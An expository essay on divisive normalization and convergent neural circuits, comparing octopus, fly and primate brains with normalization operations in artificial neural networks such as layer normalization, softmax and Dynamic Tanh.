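The vertical lobe of the octopus's brain is important for learning, and removing it impairs memory. Its layout resembles that of the mushroom body, a learning centre in insects. In both, a limited set of inputs fans out to a much larger middle layer, which converges on fewer output cells. Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular and synaptic organization of the Octopus vertical lobe*, group the mammalian cerebellum with these two structures.

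An earlier study by the same team, *Connectomics of the Octopus vulgaris vertical lobe* (2023), traced the wiring with an electron microscope and found an important difference in the middle layer.

| | Fly mushroom body | Octopus vertical lobe |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | About 50 glomeruli | About 1.8 million axons |
| Main cells of the middle layer | About 2,000 | About 22 million |
| Middle-layer cells per input | 40 | 12 |
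| Inputs received by each middle-layer cell | About 6 | 1 |

A fly's middle-layer cell can respond to a particular combination of inputs, and there are about 16 million ways to choose 6 glomeruli from 50. Each of the octopus's main cells has only one input, so any mixing of signals has to happen elsewhere. The connection from that input becomes stronger with use, so each cell may control how strongly one signal is passed on.

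The octopus also has about 400,000 cells of a more complex type in this layer. These cells are probably inhibitory, and each receives dozens to hundreds of inputs. Bidel and colleagues suggest that they subtract the overall level of activity, which could help the octopus recognise a scene in different light. This would serve a similar purpose to normalization, but nobody has measured the effect. The reconstruction also covered only a piece of one lobule, less than half a millimetre across, although the researchers expect the same wiring throughout.

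The overall layout therefore looks convergent, though the two animals seem to use it differently. However, *Cell type diversity in a developing octopus brain* reports that vertical lobe cells resemble certain mushroom body cells in their gene activity, and mentions earlier suggestions that such structures share an origin. But many of the genes active in the octopus cells are associated with learning, and cells that do similar jobs may need similar genes even if they evolved separately.

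### Telling the two histories apart

Barsotti and colleagues propose comparing complete wiring diagrams across the animal kingdom. Researchers would first compare close relatives, such as squid and octopuses, to find the wiring typical of each group, and then look for what distant groups share. At the time, nobody had mapped a cephalopod's visual circuits. Barsotti and colleagues presumed that these circuits contain an equivalent of the Hassenstein-Reichardt detector, but that remains a prediction.

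The most useful details for distinguishing common descent from independent evolution would be those that the task does not require. Shared arbitrary features of a circuit can reveal ancestry, just as copied mistakes show that one manuscript derives from another. Flies and mice both separate ON from OFF signals and compare points over time, but both steps are useful to any motion detector. The two animals differ in how they create the delay for this comparison and in which cells supply the inhibition. This pattern favours convergence, although gradual replacement of an inherited circuit's parts could also have produced it.

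### Why separate lineages find the same solution

The similarity comes partly from the task itself. Logically, a motion detector must compare signals from two points over time and combine them nonlinearly, whether it is made of neurons or silicon. The details can still vary widely, as the different motion detectors show.

*On analogies in vertebrate and insect visual systems* (Tanaka and Portugues, 2025) compares zebrafish larvae with fruit flies and reports similarities well beyond motion detection. Both animals have deeper visual structures that specialise in tasks such as holding a steady course, approaching things and avoiding them. The paper attributes these similarities to shared behavioural goals and the constraints that come with them. A flying or swimming robot would share many of these goals, unlike a program that never controls a body.

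Lineages may also converge because their environments pose the same sensory problems. The light from a surface depends on both the surface and the illumination, and strong odours activate many receptor types at once. Division helps with both problems. It should also help a machine that receives similar signals, but there is no reason to expect the same benefit for data with a different structure.

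A third reason is the limits of neurons, which carry over less well to digital hardware. A neuron that fires at most 200 times a second can produce only 20 impulses in a tenth of a second, so counting them distinguishes at most 21 levels. Gain control makes good use of these few levels, but a 34-bit digital number can cover the ten-billion-fold range of natural light without adjustment. Separate ON and OFF cells are useful because a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, whereas a digital number can have a minus sign. Chips, like brains, must limit their use of energy and wiring, but the trade-offs differ and may favour other designs.

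Distant animals build their circuits from similar parts. Inhibition through GABA and synapses that weaken with use can both produce something close to division, so two lineages might have evolved normalization independently because neurons could do it easily, even if a better solution existed. An engineer working with silicon doesn't start from those parts and would need another reason to choose normalization.

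## When an equation counts as a computation the brain performs

The argument that flies and monkeys share a computation depends heavily on one equation fitting recordings from both. But an equation with enough adjustable constants could fit recordings from many systems, even ones with little in common, without explaining any of them.

### How flexible the equation is

Physiologists have adapted the normalization equation in different ways for different systems. Putting their changes together gives

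*R*ⱼ = γ[(Σₖ *w*ⱼₖ*I*ₖ)ⁿ + β] / [σⁿ + (Σₖ αⱼₖ*I*ₖᵐ)ᵖ]

Here *I*ₖ is the activity of input *k*. The weights *w* set how strongly each input drives neuron *j*, and the weights α set how much each input adds to the pool. β is a baseline, and *m*, *n* and *p* are exponents.

That makes six constants, plus two weights for every input. A neuron with 24 inputs, one for each receptor type in Olsen and colleagues' simulation, would have 54 adjustable numbers. Two are redundant. For example, doubling all the *w* weights makes no difference if β and γ change to compensate. Some models also average the pool over recent time, which adds at least one more number.

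Particular choices turn the general equation into most of the operations described so far.

| Choice of constants | Result |
|---|---|
| No pool, no baseline, *n* = 1 | Linear filtering |
| No pool, no baseline, *n* = 2 | Squaring, a form of exponentiation |
| One input, which is also the whole pool | Saturation within one channel, as with the fly's private odours |
| All exponents 1, background light in the pool | The turtle cone |
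| *m* = 1, *n* = *p* = 1.5 | The fly's antennal lobe, which sums and then raises to a power |
| *m* = *n* = 2, *p* = 1 | The visual cortex, which raises to a power and then sums |
| All exponents 1, a delayed neighbour in the pool | The veto in a motion detector |

The exponents alone can reverse the effect of contrast. Suppose one grating of contrast *c* drives both the neuron and its pool, with *n* = 2 and σ = 10%. Raising the contrast from 20% to 100% increases the response from 0.80 to 0.99 if *m* × *p* is 2, and from 2.1 to 9.1 if it is 1.5, but reduces the response from 0.21 to 0.10 if it is 2.5.

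Researchers rarely fit all these numbers at once, but they choose which terms to include, sometimes for convenience. *A Two-Stage Cascade Model of BOLD Responses in Human Visual Cortex*, which models brain scans, gave the pool the same spatial extent as the filters to greatly reduce the number of parameters.

### Two chemicals and one receptor

The same equation describes a simple chemical reaction. Suppose chemical A activates a receptor, chemical B blocks it, and only one molecule can bind at a time. Let *A* and *B* be their concentrations, and let *K* and *K*_B be their dissociation constants, which are lower for chemicals that bind more tightly.

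At equilibrium, for every free receptor there are *A*/*K* receptors bound to A and *B*/*K*_B bound to B. The fraction bound to A is therefore

(*A*/*K*) / (1 + *A*/*K* + *B*/*K*_B)

Multiplying top and bottom by *K* gives

response = *A* / [*A* + *K*(1 + *B*/*K*_B)] = *A* / [*K* + *A* + (*K*/*K*_B)*B*]

This is the normalization equation with an exponent of 1. *K* replaces σ, and the pool is *A* plus a weighted amount of *B*.

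If *K* is 10 and *K*_B is 5, a concentration of 10 units of A activates half the receptors. Adding 20 units of B cuts that to 17%. At 100 units of A, the same amount of B cuts the response only from 91% to 67%. B raises the half-maximal concentration of A from 10 to 50 but leaves the maximum response unchanged. A mask has the same effect in the visual cortex, as does a public odour in the fly.

*Front-end Weber-Fechner gain control enhances the fidelity of combinatorial odor coding* (Kadakia and Emonet, 2019) models odour receptors as channels that switch between an active and an inactive form and bind one odour molecule at a time. The model's equation reduces to the competition formula if A binds only the active form, B binds only the inactive form, and almost all unbound channels are inactive. A receptor neuron in a fly's antenna could then produce a normalization curve without input from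 any other neuron.

Two systems need more than a shared equation to share a computation. Otherwise, a dish of receptors would share one with the monkey's visual cortex, and the first premise of the argument about silicon, that one computation recurs in distant lineages, would be true but trivial. A better case for a canonical computation would include a prediction that could have failed, better performance than specific alternative models, experimental control of the pool, a role in the animal's behaviour, and recurrence in data other than those that suggested the idea.

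### Predictions that could fail

In *The divisive normalization model of V1 neurons*, Sawada and Petrov (2017) propose a rule that limits the model's flexibility. The constants may differ between neurons, but each neuron's constants must stay the same for all stimuli.

One study reviewed 30 effects that physiologists had found in the primary visual cortex (V1) and simulated dozens of key experiments with a standard set of constants. The simulations reproduced the results qualitatively, which is a useful check that the model's successes are compatible with one another. But the model's supporters already knew that it could explain several of these effects, including contrast saturation, so reproducing those was a weak test.

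The rule also produces riskier predictions. In *Identifying Falsifiable Predictions of the Divisive Normalization Model of V1 Neurons*, Sawada and Petrov trace three effects to the baseline β. A simplified version of their equation shows the connection:

*R* = (*c* + β)² / (σ² + *c*²)

The neuron is silent whenever *c* + β is negative. For a stimulus that suits the neuron half as well, *c*/2 replaces *c* in the numerator. With σ = 10%, neurons with positive and negative baselines respond very differently.

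| | β = 5 | β = −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Response with no stimulus | 0.25 | 0 |
| Response to the best stimulus at 20% contrast | 1.25 | 0.45 |
| Response to the best stimulus at 100% contrast | 1.09 | 0.89 |
| Half-suited stimulus, as a share of the best, at 20% contrast | 36% | 11% |
| Half-suited stimulus, as a share of the best, at 100% contrast | 27% | 22% |

With the positive baseline, the neuron fires at rest, so light in the wrong part of its patch can visibly lower its firing. Its response falls at very high contrast, and it becomes less selective as contrast drops. With the negative baseline, the neuron has no resting activity to lower, its response never falls at high contrast, and it becomes more selective as contrast drops.

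Sawada and Petrov therefore predict that simple cells come in two groups, each with its own set of three properties. They measure selectivity by how sharply a cell prefers bars of a certain width. A cell that fires less when light falls in the wrong place but becomes more selective at low contrast would count against the model. Testing this prediction requires measuring all three properties in the same cells.

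Another demanding test is to use one kind of data to predict another. Chapochnikov, Pehlevan and Chklovskii (2023), in *Normative and mechanistic model of an adaptive circuit for efficient encoding*, did this for the fruit fly larva, which has only 21 olfactory receptor neurons on each side. They started with recordings of these neurons' responses to 34 odours at five concentrations. They assumed that the circuit should preserve the similarities between odours as signals pass to the inhibitory local neurons, and calculated how strongly each receptor neuron should connect to them.

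The calculated connection strengths largely matched the synapse counts in a separately published wiring diagram. Chapochnikov and colleagues had designed the model to have the same general layout as the real circuit, but they did not take the strengths from the diagram, so the match could easily have failed. The comparison is limited because the diagram came from a larva only six hours old, and synapse counts are an imperfect guide to how strongly neurons affect each other.

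This success supports their principle more clearly than it supports normalization. In the model, inhibition shrinks the patterns of activity that vary most across odours, which weakens the correlations between neurons (partial whitening). The inhibition also makes responses to different odours more similar in overall size, which Chapochnikov and colleagues identify with divisive normalization.

But one version of their model is linear, and a linear circuit with fixed connections always doubles its output when its input doubles. Suppose the circuit multiplies activity by 0.4 along the most variable direction and by 0.9 along another. A strong odour with activity of 100 and 10 in these directions becomes 40 and 9, and a weak one with 10 and 10 becomes 4 and 9. This reduces the strong response from about seven times the size of the weak one to about four times. Yet doubling the input for either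 odour would still double the output, whereas the normalization equation would make the output level off as the input grew, so "normalization" refers to two different operations here.

### Rivals outside and inside the equation

How strongly a better fit supports a model depends on which other model it is compared with. Fang and colleagues found that a model without division explained about as much of their brain-scan data as the model with the untuned pool. Both models raised their output to a power, which can partly mimic normalization.

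*Effect of Cross-Orientation Normalization on Different Neural Measures* compares three versions of normalization. Such a comparison can improve the equation but cannot show that division is necessary. *The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex* compares normalization with two other models, a weighted sum and a weighted average. But the normalization equation approximates a sum when σ is large and an average when σ is small, so it can hardly fit the data worse than either model. A fair comparison therefore requires testing the models' predictions on new data.

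Burg and colleagues (2021), in *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex*, ran a more informative comparison of models. They used recordings from 166 neurons in two awake monkeys that saw a series of natural images and textures for 60 milliseconds each. They scored each model by the share of explainable variance it captured, leaving out random variation between repeated showings of the same image.

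| Model | Explainable variance captured |
|---|---|
| One linear filter per neuron, with a nonlinear output | 16.3% |
| Subunit model, which combines several filters | 46.6% |
| Subunits with a uniform normalization pool | 48.9% |
| Subunits with a learned normalization pool | 49.6% |
| Three-layer artificial neural network | 52.3% |

Most of the benefit of normalization came from the uniform pool, which had 32 weights. The learned pool had 1,024, one for every pairing of the model's 32 filters, and raised the score by a further 0.7 percentage points.

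The learned normalization model did reproduce one classic effect outside its training data, which contained only responses to natural images and textures. When Burg and colleagues gave it simulated gratings, about half its cells showed cross-orientation suppression of at least 10%. The subunit model showed almost none.

But in the subunit model, one filter's output could not suppress another's, because the model had no normalization pool and Burg and colleagues did not allow negative weights in the final stage of these models. The normalization model's advantage over it therefore shows that suppression between features matters, but not that the suppression is division. The neural network, which could combine features in other ways, also learned cross-orientation suppression, though in fewer cells, and it predicted the recordings better than the normalization model did.

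*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) discusses a similar complaint by Bowers and colleagues about comparisons between artificial neural networks and human minds. They argue that outperforming a rival model is poor evidence for a claim if the test could not have shown the claim to be false. A test of normalization that meets this standard needs rival models that suppress responses without dividing them. *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization* considers two models in which neurons also compete. In sparse coding, few active neurons represent each image, and in predictive coding, neurons signal the error in a prediction.

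Sometimes the same equation can describe two rival computations. A walking fly can hold a straight course towards a goal, and a group of neurons called FC2 represents the goal's direction as a peak of activity. Earlier experiments showed that activating some of these neurons suppresses the others. This suppression might select one goal from several (winner-take-all), or it might only limit the total activity.

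Nanni and Lee (2026), in *How the fly holds a single goal*, examined this question with a wiring diagram and simulations. Four FB5A cells contact all 85 FC2 neurons about equally. The usual winner-take-all circuit also needs neighbouring neurons to excite one another, and Nanni and Lee found no good evidence of such connections.

They then gave simulated circuits two competing goals and started the activity near one goal or the other. In a winner-take-all circuit, the starting point should affect the result. A control circuit with added local excitation settled in directions 114 degrees apart, depending on where it began. Circuits with only global inhibition settled in almost the same direction from both starting points.

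The exponent complicates this comparison, because normalization with a large exponent behaves much like winner-take-all. If σ is negligible, inputs of 10 and 7 receive 67% and 33% of the total response with an exponent of 2, but 99% and 1% with an exponent of 12. In Nanni and Lee's model, both goals remained at an exponent of 2, and one disappeared only at about 12 or above. At very high exponents, the stronger goal was often the one that disappeared, because small irregularities in the wiring determined which goal remained. But Nanni and Lee did not measure the exponent in flies; they chose 2 because it gave one clean peak for a single goal.

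A selector could also work through hΔ cells, which link opposite directions. With these cells included, the simulated circuit settled in directions 24 degrees apart, and at most 38 degrees apart when the links were stronger. Nanni and Lee required 60 degrees for winner-take-all, but they chose that threshold themselves and regard an hΔ selector as the main open alternative.

### Control of the pool

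Until experimenters change the pool directly, the denominator is a guess about what produces the responses. Olsen and colleagues changed the pool in the fly's antennal lobe. Their controls also rule out competition at the receptor, because the public odour did not affect the receptor neurons that feed VM7.

The equation's numerator, which represents the driving input, also needs checking. *Contrast-Dependence of Temporal Frequency Tuning in Mouse V1* reports that the normalization equation fitted the mouse cortex's responses to gratings that changed at different speeds. But the fit implied a driving input that favoured slower changes than the signals researchers had measured in the thalamus, a mismatch that the fit alone did not reveal. Something may filter the signal on its way to the cortex, or the equation may fit for the wrong reason.

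Nanni and Lee propose silencing FB5A while a fly has two competing goals and recording from the FC2 goal cells. If FB5A inhibits all the neurons equally, total activity should rise while the ratio between the two peaks stays the same. If the circuit contains a local selector, a different peak might come to dominate. If activity stays level or falls, FB5A is not inhibitory. This is possible because FB5A's transmitter has only been predicted from electron microscope images, and Nanni and Lee doubt that it is GABA.

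The experiment would be a good way to test whether the inhibition is global. It would not test well whether the inhibition is divisive, because the ratio also stayed the same in the simulations with subtractive inhibition. Flies also tend to commit to one goal, so there may be only a brief period with two peaks to compare.

### What the animal uses

There is less evidence that division affects behaviour. Olsen and colleagues showed only in a simulation that it helps with recognising odours. FC2 neurons help steer the fly, but nobody has shown that normalising their activity makes it steer better. Such evidence is difficult but possible to obtain. When Groschner and colleagues removed a receptor involved in multiplication from the fly's motion detectors, the flies turned too far.

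Competition for a receptor shows which of the five criteria matter most. It easily passes the first three because the formula predicts new measurements, pharmacologists can compare it with other kinds of blocking, and they control the pool by adding more of chemical B. Competition also recurs in far more tissues than normalization does. These criteria can show that an equation describes a process accurately, but not whether the process is a computation or ordinary chemistry.

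A role in behaviour is a better test, but it needs a narrow definition, because a drug that competes for a receptor can change behaviour too. The animal should depend on the ratio itself, for instance because later neurons need a signal that changes little with the strength of the stimulus. A chemical process inside one cell could meet this standard. Kadakia and Emonet simulated 50 types of receptor neuron that adjust their own sensitivity according to the average odour concentration. The adjustment kept each odour's pattern of activity recognisable against different backgrounds and over a wide range of concentrations, much the same benefit that Olsen and colleagues found for inhibition between channels.

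### A family of related computations

Defenders of canonical computations accept that the constants vary. Louie and Glimcher argue that conservation applies to the algorithmic form and not to its biological implementation. On this view, related computations should share a form but differ in their constants. Odours and images have different statistics, so there is no reason to expect a fly's antennal lobe and a monkey's visual cortex to have the same exponent or pool.

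Steel and rubber springs differ in stiffness, but each spring's stiffness stays fixed, so an engineer can measure it with one weight and predict how far another weight will stretch the spring. This makes Hooke's law informative, and Sawada and Petrov hold neurons to the same standard. However, almost any solid stretches in proportion to a small enough load, so two objects that obey the law may have little else in common. The same may be true of systems that perform division, which tends to appear whenever inputs compete for a limited supply, such as the binding sites on receptors or the transmitter in a synapse.

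The defenders' case is strongest where the constants vary for a reason. Theories that treat normalization as a way to reduce redundancy predict that neurons with similar preferences should suppress each other most, since natural images tend to activate them together. Burg and colleagues found this pattern in the normalization pool they learned from monkey data. Filters with the most similar orientations contributed about 2.3 times as much as filters at right angles, which is unlikely to result from random imperfections in the cortex. In the fly larva, the connections to some of the inhibitory neurons also reflect which receptor neurons tend to be active together. This similarity in what the inhibition is for is better evidence that the computations are related than two curves with the same shape.

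## The same operations in artificial neural networks

Artificial neural networks run on digital chips, and many contain operations that resemble those of nervous systems. They consist of simple units in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and usually applies a nonlinear function, such as a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors on a task.

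Engineers build some operations into a network's design. Others appear during training without anyone specifying them, and only these resemble traits that evolved convergently. A built-in operation is closer to an inherited trait. Designers copy it from earlier networks or from neuroscience, so its presence in thousands of networks may go back to one decision.

### Normalization by design

AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012, had a step called local response normalization:

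*R*ⱼ = *a*ⱼ / (*c* + α Σₖ *a*ₖ²)ᵝ

Here *a*ⱼ is a unit's output after the ReLU, and the sum covers a few other features at the same place in the image. The constants *c*, α and β are fixed in advance. Apart from the exponents, this is the equation for divisive normalization.

Most later networks use a different formula, which Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, write as

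*y*ⱼ = γ(*x*ⱼ − μ) / √(*s*² + ε) + β

where μ and *s*² are the mean and variance of a pool of values, γ and β are learned, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In batch normalization, the pool is the same feature's values across a batch of training examples. In layer normalization, it is all the units in one layer for a single example (or a single token, such as a fragment of text). RMSNorm uses the same pool as layer normalization but does not subtract the mean.

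Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

*p*ⱼ = exp(*x*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*x*ₖ)

Networks use softmax to express their outputs as probabilities. Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, also use it to set how much weight each part of the input gets.

| Operation | What it pools | Subtracts the mean? | Constant in the denominator | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
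| Divisive normalization in brains | A group of neurons responding to the current stimulus | No | Large enough to matter | Probably to keep responses in range and reduce redundancy |
| Local response normalization | A few features at one place | No | Yes | Competition between features |
| Batch normalization | One feature across many examples | Yes | Negligible | Faster, more stable training |
| Layer normalization | All units in a layer, for one example | Yes | Negligible | Faster, more stable training |
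| RMSNorm | All units in a layer, for one example | No | Negligible | Faster, more stable training |
| Softmax | All the alternatives | No, but a shared offset cancels | None | Probabilities and attention weights |

Ren, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *Normalizing the Normalizers*, treated batch and layer normalization as special cases of divisive normalization. RMSNorm is an even closer match. If we leave out the learned constants and square its output for a layer of *C* units, we get

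*y*ⱼ² = *Cx*ⱼ² / (*C*ε + Σₖ *x*ₖ²)

which is the normalization equation with an exponent of 2. But the size of the constant makes a large difference. In the earlier example with a σ of 10%, a grating with 20% contrast produced a response of 0.80. A grating with 2% contrast would produce 0.04. If σ were almost zero, both responses would be close to 1. Layer normalization and RMSNorm therefore discard nearly all information about the overall strength of their input, whereas neurons keep much of it. Ren and colleagues found that adding a larger constant to layer normalization improved its performance.

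Batch normalization is less like the biological operation than its formula suggests. After training, the network uses a fixed mean and variance from the training data, so the step shifts and rescales each unit by the same amounts for every input, and a masking stimulus cannot change a unit's gain. *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures*, a study of selective listening, used layer normalization in its model partly because it depends on the current stimulus, as normalization in sensory systems does.

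Doubling softmax inputs of 1, 2 and 3 changes their shares from 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 to 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87, whereas division by a pool would leave the shares unchanged. This difference disappears if the inputs are logarithms, with *x*ⱼ = *n* log *D*ⱼ, because exp(*x*ⱼ) is then *D*ⱼⁿ and softmax becomes the normalization equation with a σ of zero. As with the *Limulus* eye, whether the operations match depends on which quantity is treated as the input.

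### Different reasons to normalize

Engineers adopted batch and layer normalization mainly because they make training easier. *Integrating Flexible Normalization into Mid-Level Representations of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) contrasts this with normalization models in neuroscience, which started from recordings of neurons. The two kinds of normalization could still overlap in purpose if normalization also helps brains learn.

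In *Inhibitory normalization of error signals improves learning in neural circuits*, Eyono, Levenstein and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory units. The networks classified small pictures of clothing whose brightness varied at random. Standard layer normalization improved their accuracy, especially when brightness varied widely. The researchers then removed it and trained inhibitory units to do the same job, one group by subtracting and another by dividing. These units normalized the excitatory activity, but the networks classified the pictures less accurately than those with layer normalization.

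The reason was that layer normalization also changes the error signals that training sends backwards through the layers. When Eyono and colleagues applied the same changes to the error signals in the inhibitory networks, accuracy rose to match layer normalization. Subtracting the mean from the error signals was enough to produce this benefit, while rescaling them had little effect. The physiologists' equation does not include this subtraction from backward signals.

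Shen, Wang and Navlakha (2021), in *A Correspondence between Normalization Strategies in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, compare these methods with homeostatic plasticity, a different set of mechanisms in the brain. These mechanisms keep neurons' activity within a working range, for example by scaling all of a neuron's synapses up or down. Shen and colleagues find parallels at four scales, from a single neuron to a whole network, and call the biological and artificial methods "functionally equivalent" because both push networks towards using all their neurons equally. Homeostatic plasticity may match batch normalization better than the fast division in the visual cortex does, since it too depends on activity over many inputs. But the parallel is between their goals, which methods with very different arithmetic can share.

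Divisive normalization can improve a network that already uses batch normalization, which suggests that the two do different jobs. Miller et al. (2022), in *Divisive Feature Normalization Improves Image Recognition Performance in AlexNet*, added division between related features to all five of the network's convolutional layers, which apply the same filters across the image. Accuracy generally rose by 1 to 2 percentage points, whether the network had no other normalization or already used batch normalization. Networks with both divisive and batch normalization performed best. Division also concentrated activity in fewer units, while the standard methods spread it more evenly. *Implementing Divisive Normalization in CNNs Improves Robustness to Common Image Corruptions* reports another benefit, from adding division at a stage modelled on the primary visual cortex. These results suggest that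 the biological operation, when engineers add it, is useful in digital hardware for some of the same tasks.

### A circuit that normalization keeps stable

Recurrent networks can be hard to train because small disturbances may grow until activity runs out of control. Rawat, Heeger and Martiniani (2024), in *Unconditional stability of a recurrent neural circuit implementing divisive normalization*, showed that division can prevent this. They studied a relative of Heeger and Zemlianova's circuit with one type of excitatory cell and one type of inhibitory cell. With a single cell of each type, and the excitatory cell feeding back onto itself, the equations are

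τ₁ d*v*/d*t* = −*v*√*a* + *BD*

τ₂ d*a*/d*t* = −*a* + *B*²σ² + *wv*²*a*

where *v* is the excitatory cell's voltage, *a* the inhibitory cell's voltage, *D* the driving input, *B* the input gain, *w* the cell's weight in the pool, and τ₁ and τ₂ the cells' time constants. When both voltages are steady, *v* = *BD*/√*a* and *a* = *B*²(σ² + *wD*²). The firing rate *R* = *v*² is therefore *D*² / (σ² + *wD*²), as in the normalization equation.

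A small disturbance *x* from this state behaves like a weight on a spring with friction:

d²*x*/d*t*² + *F* d*x*/d*t* + *Kx* = 0

with *K* = √*a* / (τ₁τ₂) and *F* = √*a*/τ₁ + (1 − *wR*)/τ₂. The disturbance dies away if *K* and *F* are both positive. *K* always is. *F* could be negative only if *wR* were greater than 1, but *wR* = *wD*² / (σ² + *wD*²), which is always less than 1. The ceiling that division puts on the response therefore keeps the friction positive, whatever the input or the constants.

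Rawat and colleagues proved this for any number of cells if each excitatory cell feeds back only onto itself. With more general feedback, their proof covers one cell of each type, and simulations suggest that larger circuits are stable too. The circuits could learn without the usual limits on the size of each training correction. They classified still images better than other brain-like circuit models and performed about as well on sequences as LSTMs, a standard type of recurrent network. Both neurons and silicon could benefit from stability, so it is a better reason to expect division in both than the ease of building division from synapses.

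### Transformers without a pool

Nearly all modern networks have normalization layers, but these may not be necessary. Zhu and colleagues replaced them in Transformers with a function called Dynamic Tanh, tanh(α*x*), where α is a single learned number for the whole layer. Tanh is an S-shaped function that hardly changes small inputs but squashes large ones to between −1 and 1. Dynamic Tanh acts on each unit separately, without pooling across units.

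The results were almost the same. An image classifier scored 82.5% with Dynamic Tanh and 82.3% with layer normalization. In language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, replacing RMSNorm with Dynamic Tanh changed the training loss by at most 0.01. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) then reported that another S-shaped function outperformed Dynamic Tanh, layer normalization and RMSNorm on tasks involving images, speech and DNA.

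Zhu and colleagues chose tanh because layer normalization produces a similar curve. About 99% of the values they examined fell in its nearly straight middle section, and it squashed the few extreme ones. RMSNorm shows where the curve comes from. If we hold the other units fixed and let *S* be the sum of their squared values, its output for one unit is close to

*y* = √*C* · *x* / √(*x*² + *S*)

which is S-shaped. Replacing *S* with a learned constant removes the pool but keeps the curve. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives Dynamic Tanh itself from RMSNorm. In biological terms, the network has exchanged normalization by a population for saturation within one channel, as in the fly's response to a private odour.

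Dynamic Tanh keeps part of what normalization does. During training, α closely followed the inverse of the spread of the layer's inputs, so the network adjusted its gain slowly through learning rather than separately for each input. Training failed when the squashing was removed. Dynamic Tanh also did not work well as a replacement for batch normalization in ResNets, an older type of image network. Squashing is not always necessary, though, because a method that limits the weights instead matched layer normalization in the same image tests.

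Pooled normalization is therefore useful in Transformers but not necessary, and nearly all of them use it largely because designers copied what worked. Similarly, finding divisive normalization in the brains of many animals does not show that it is the only operation that could serve its purpose.

### Training a network with the fly's wiring

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known attempt to produce a biological computation through training. The team built a network of 45,669 model neurons of 64 cell types. They took the connections and the number of synapses in each from a wiring diagram of the fly's circuit, and used data on neurotransmitters and receptors to decide whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory. That left 734 unknown parameters, which set the neurons'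 time constants and resting voltages and the strength of each type of synapse.

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of their network to estimate the direction and speed of motion across scenes from an animated film, without using any recordings from flies. They compared the model neurons with the results of 26 experimental studies. Together, the networks correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more strongly to light or dark. As in the fly, T4 cells became selective for the direction of moving bright edges and T5 cells for the direction of moving dark edges, while their input neurons remained unselective.

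With the real wiring but random values for the unknown numbers instead of trained ones, the networks still predicted which cells prefer light or dark, but predicted direction selectivity poorly. The wiring therefore largely determined the split into ON and OFF pathways, and only direction selectivity depended on training. Even for direction selectivity, the wiring already brought the right signals together on each T4 cell.

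The trained circuit also differs from the fly's. Its T4 cells suppress responses to motion in the null direction but do not enhance responses to motion in the preferred direction. Lappalainen and colleagues note that this agrees with some voltage recordings, but Groschner and colleagues found that real T4 cells amplify signals when inhibition lifts. The model neurons only add their input currents, so they could not have learned this amplification, which is a form of multiplication.

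Training also did not always reach the same solution. In one group of networks, T4c cells preferred upward motion, as they do in flies. In a second group they preferred downward motion, and in a third they had no preference. The average errors of the three groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so a circuit with the direction reversed did the task almost as well. According to *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026), none of the 50 networks has the correct direction selectivity in all eight subtypes of T4 and T5. The close match to the fly appears only when researchers average over a group of networks.

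Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, compared the same 50 fly-based networks with ordinary convolutional networks trained on the same task. The smallest had 8,161 adjustable numbers, about as many as a fly-based network and its motion readout combined. In the reverse-phi test, 46 of the 50 fly-based networks produced backward motion estimates at one combination of stripe width and speed. At another combination, all ten of the small and medium convolutional networks did too, so the illusion does not require the fly's wiring. Dhawan points out that the stimulus contains a pattern moving backwards, which any motion-energy detector could pick up. Reverse-phi in both flies and people is therefore weaker evidence that they share an algorithm.

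The still patterns that make flies turn were a harder test. For each of the two versions of the pattern, only 3 of the 50 fly-based networks responded as flies do, and none did so for both. The convolutional networks also failed. Silencing T4 and T5 severely impaired motion estimates in 40 of the 50 networks, but the other ten kept more of the ability than real flies do when these cells are silenced.

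The fly's wiring may also suit visual tasks other than motion detection. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) trained a network with measured fly wiring to recognise colours and shapes and to tell numbers of objects apart. This network outperformed networks with the same number of neurons and synapses but randomized connections. Motion training may therefore have succeeded partly because it began with a circuit that had already evolved for vision in general.

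### Approaching objects

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Shallow neural networks trained to detect collisions*, built much less of the fly's structure into their networks. They modelled LPLC2 neurons, which help trigger a fly's escape jump. Each neuron has four branches, each of which receives signals about motion in one direction. Because the branches extend outwards in those same directions, the cell responds strongly when the edges of an object spread out from the centre of its view, as they do when the object is on a collision course.

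Hassenstein-Reichardt detectors supplied the input, so motion detection was built in. Zhou and colleagues also required the weights to be symmetrical. Training determined the locations in the scene where motion in each direction would excite or inhibit the unit. The networks learned to distinguish objects on a collision course from near misses, retreating objects and rotation of the whole scene.

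Single-unit networks trained from 200 random starting points settled into two opposite arrangements, except in some runs where nearly all the weights fell to zero. One favoured outward motion and resembled LPLC2. The other favoured inward motion and performed better when the network had only one unit. With enough units, both detected collisions accurately. The outward networks also reproduced many responses that physiologists had recorded from LPLC2 neurons. The task explains why a detector like LPLC2 works, but does not by itself explain why flies have it rather than the inward type.

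### Locating sounds

Networks trained to locate sounds also start with components modeled on biology. In *Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments*, two simulated inner ears send signals to a deep network, which learns from the sounds' true positions to estimate their direction and height. The network outputs a probability distribution over locations, so it can represent how uncertain its estimate is. It has to learn how to combine the two ears' signals during training.

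*A deep learning framework for understanding cochlear implants* reports that networks trained on natural hearing tasks reproduce a wide range of human behaviour and give the best current predictions of responses in the human auditory cortex, though with some significant discrepancies. The networks in the paper have filtering, rectification and normalization built in, so any gain control they show cannot be attributed entirely to training.

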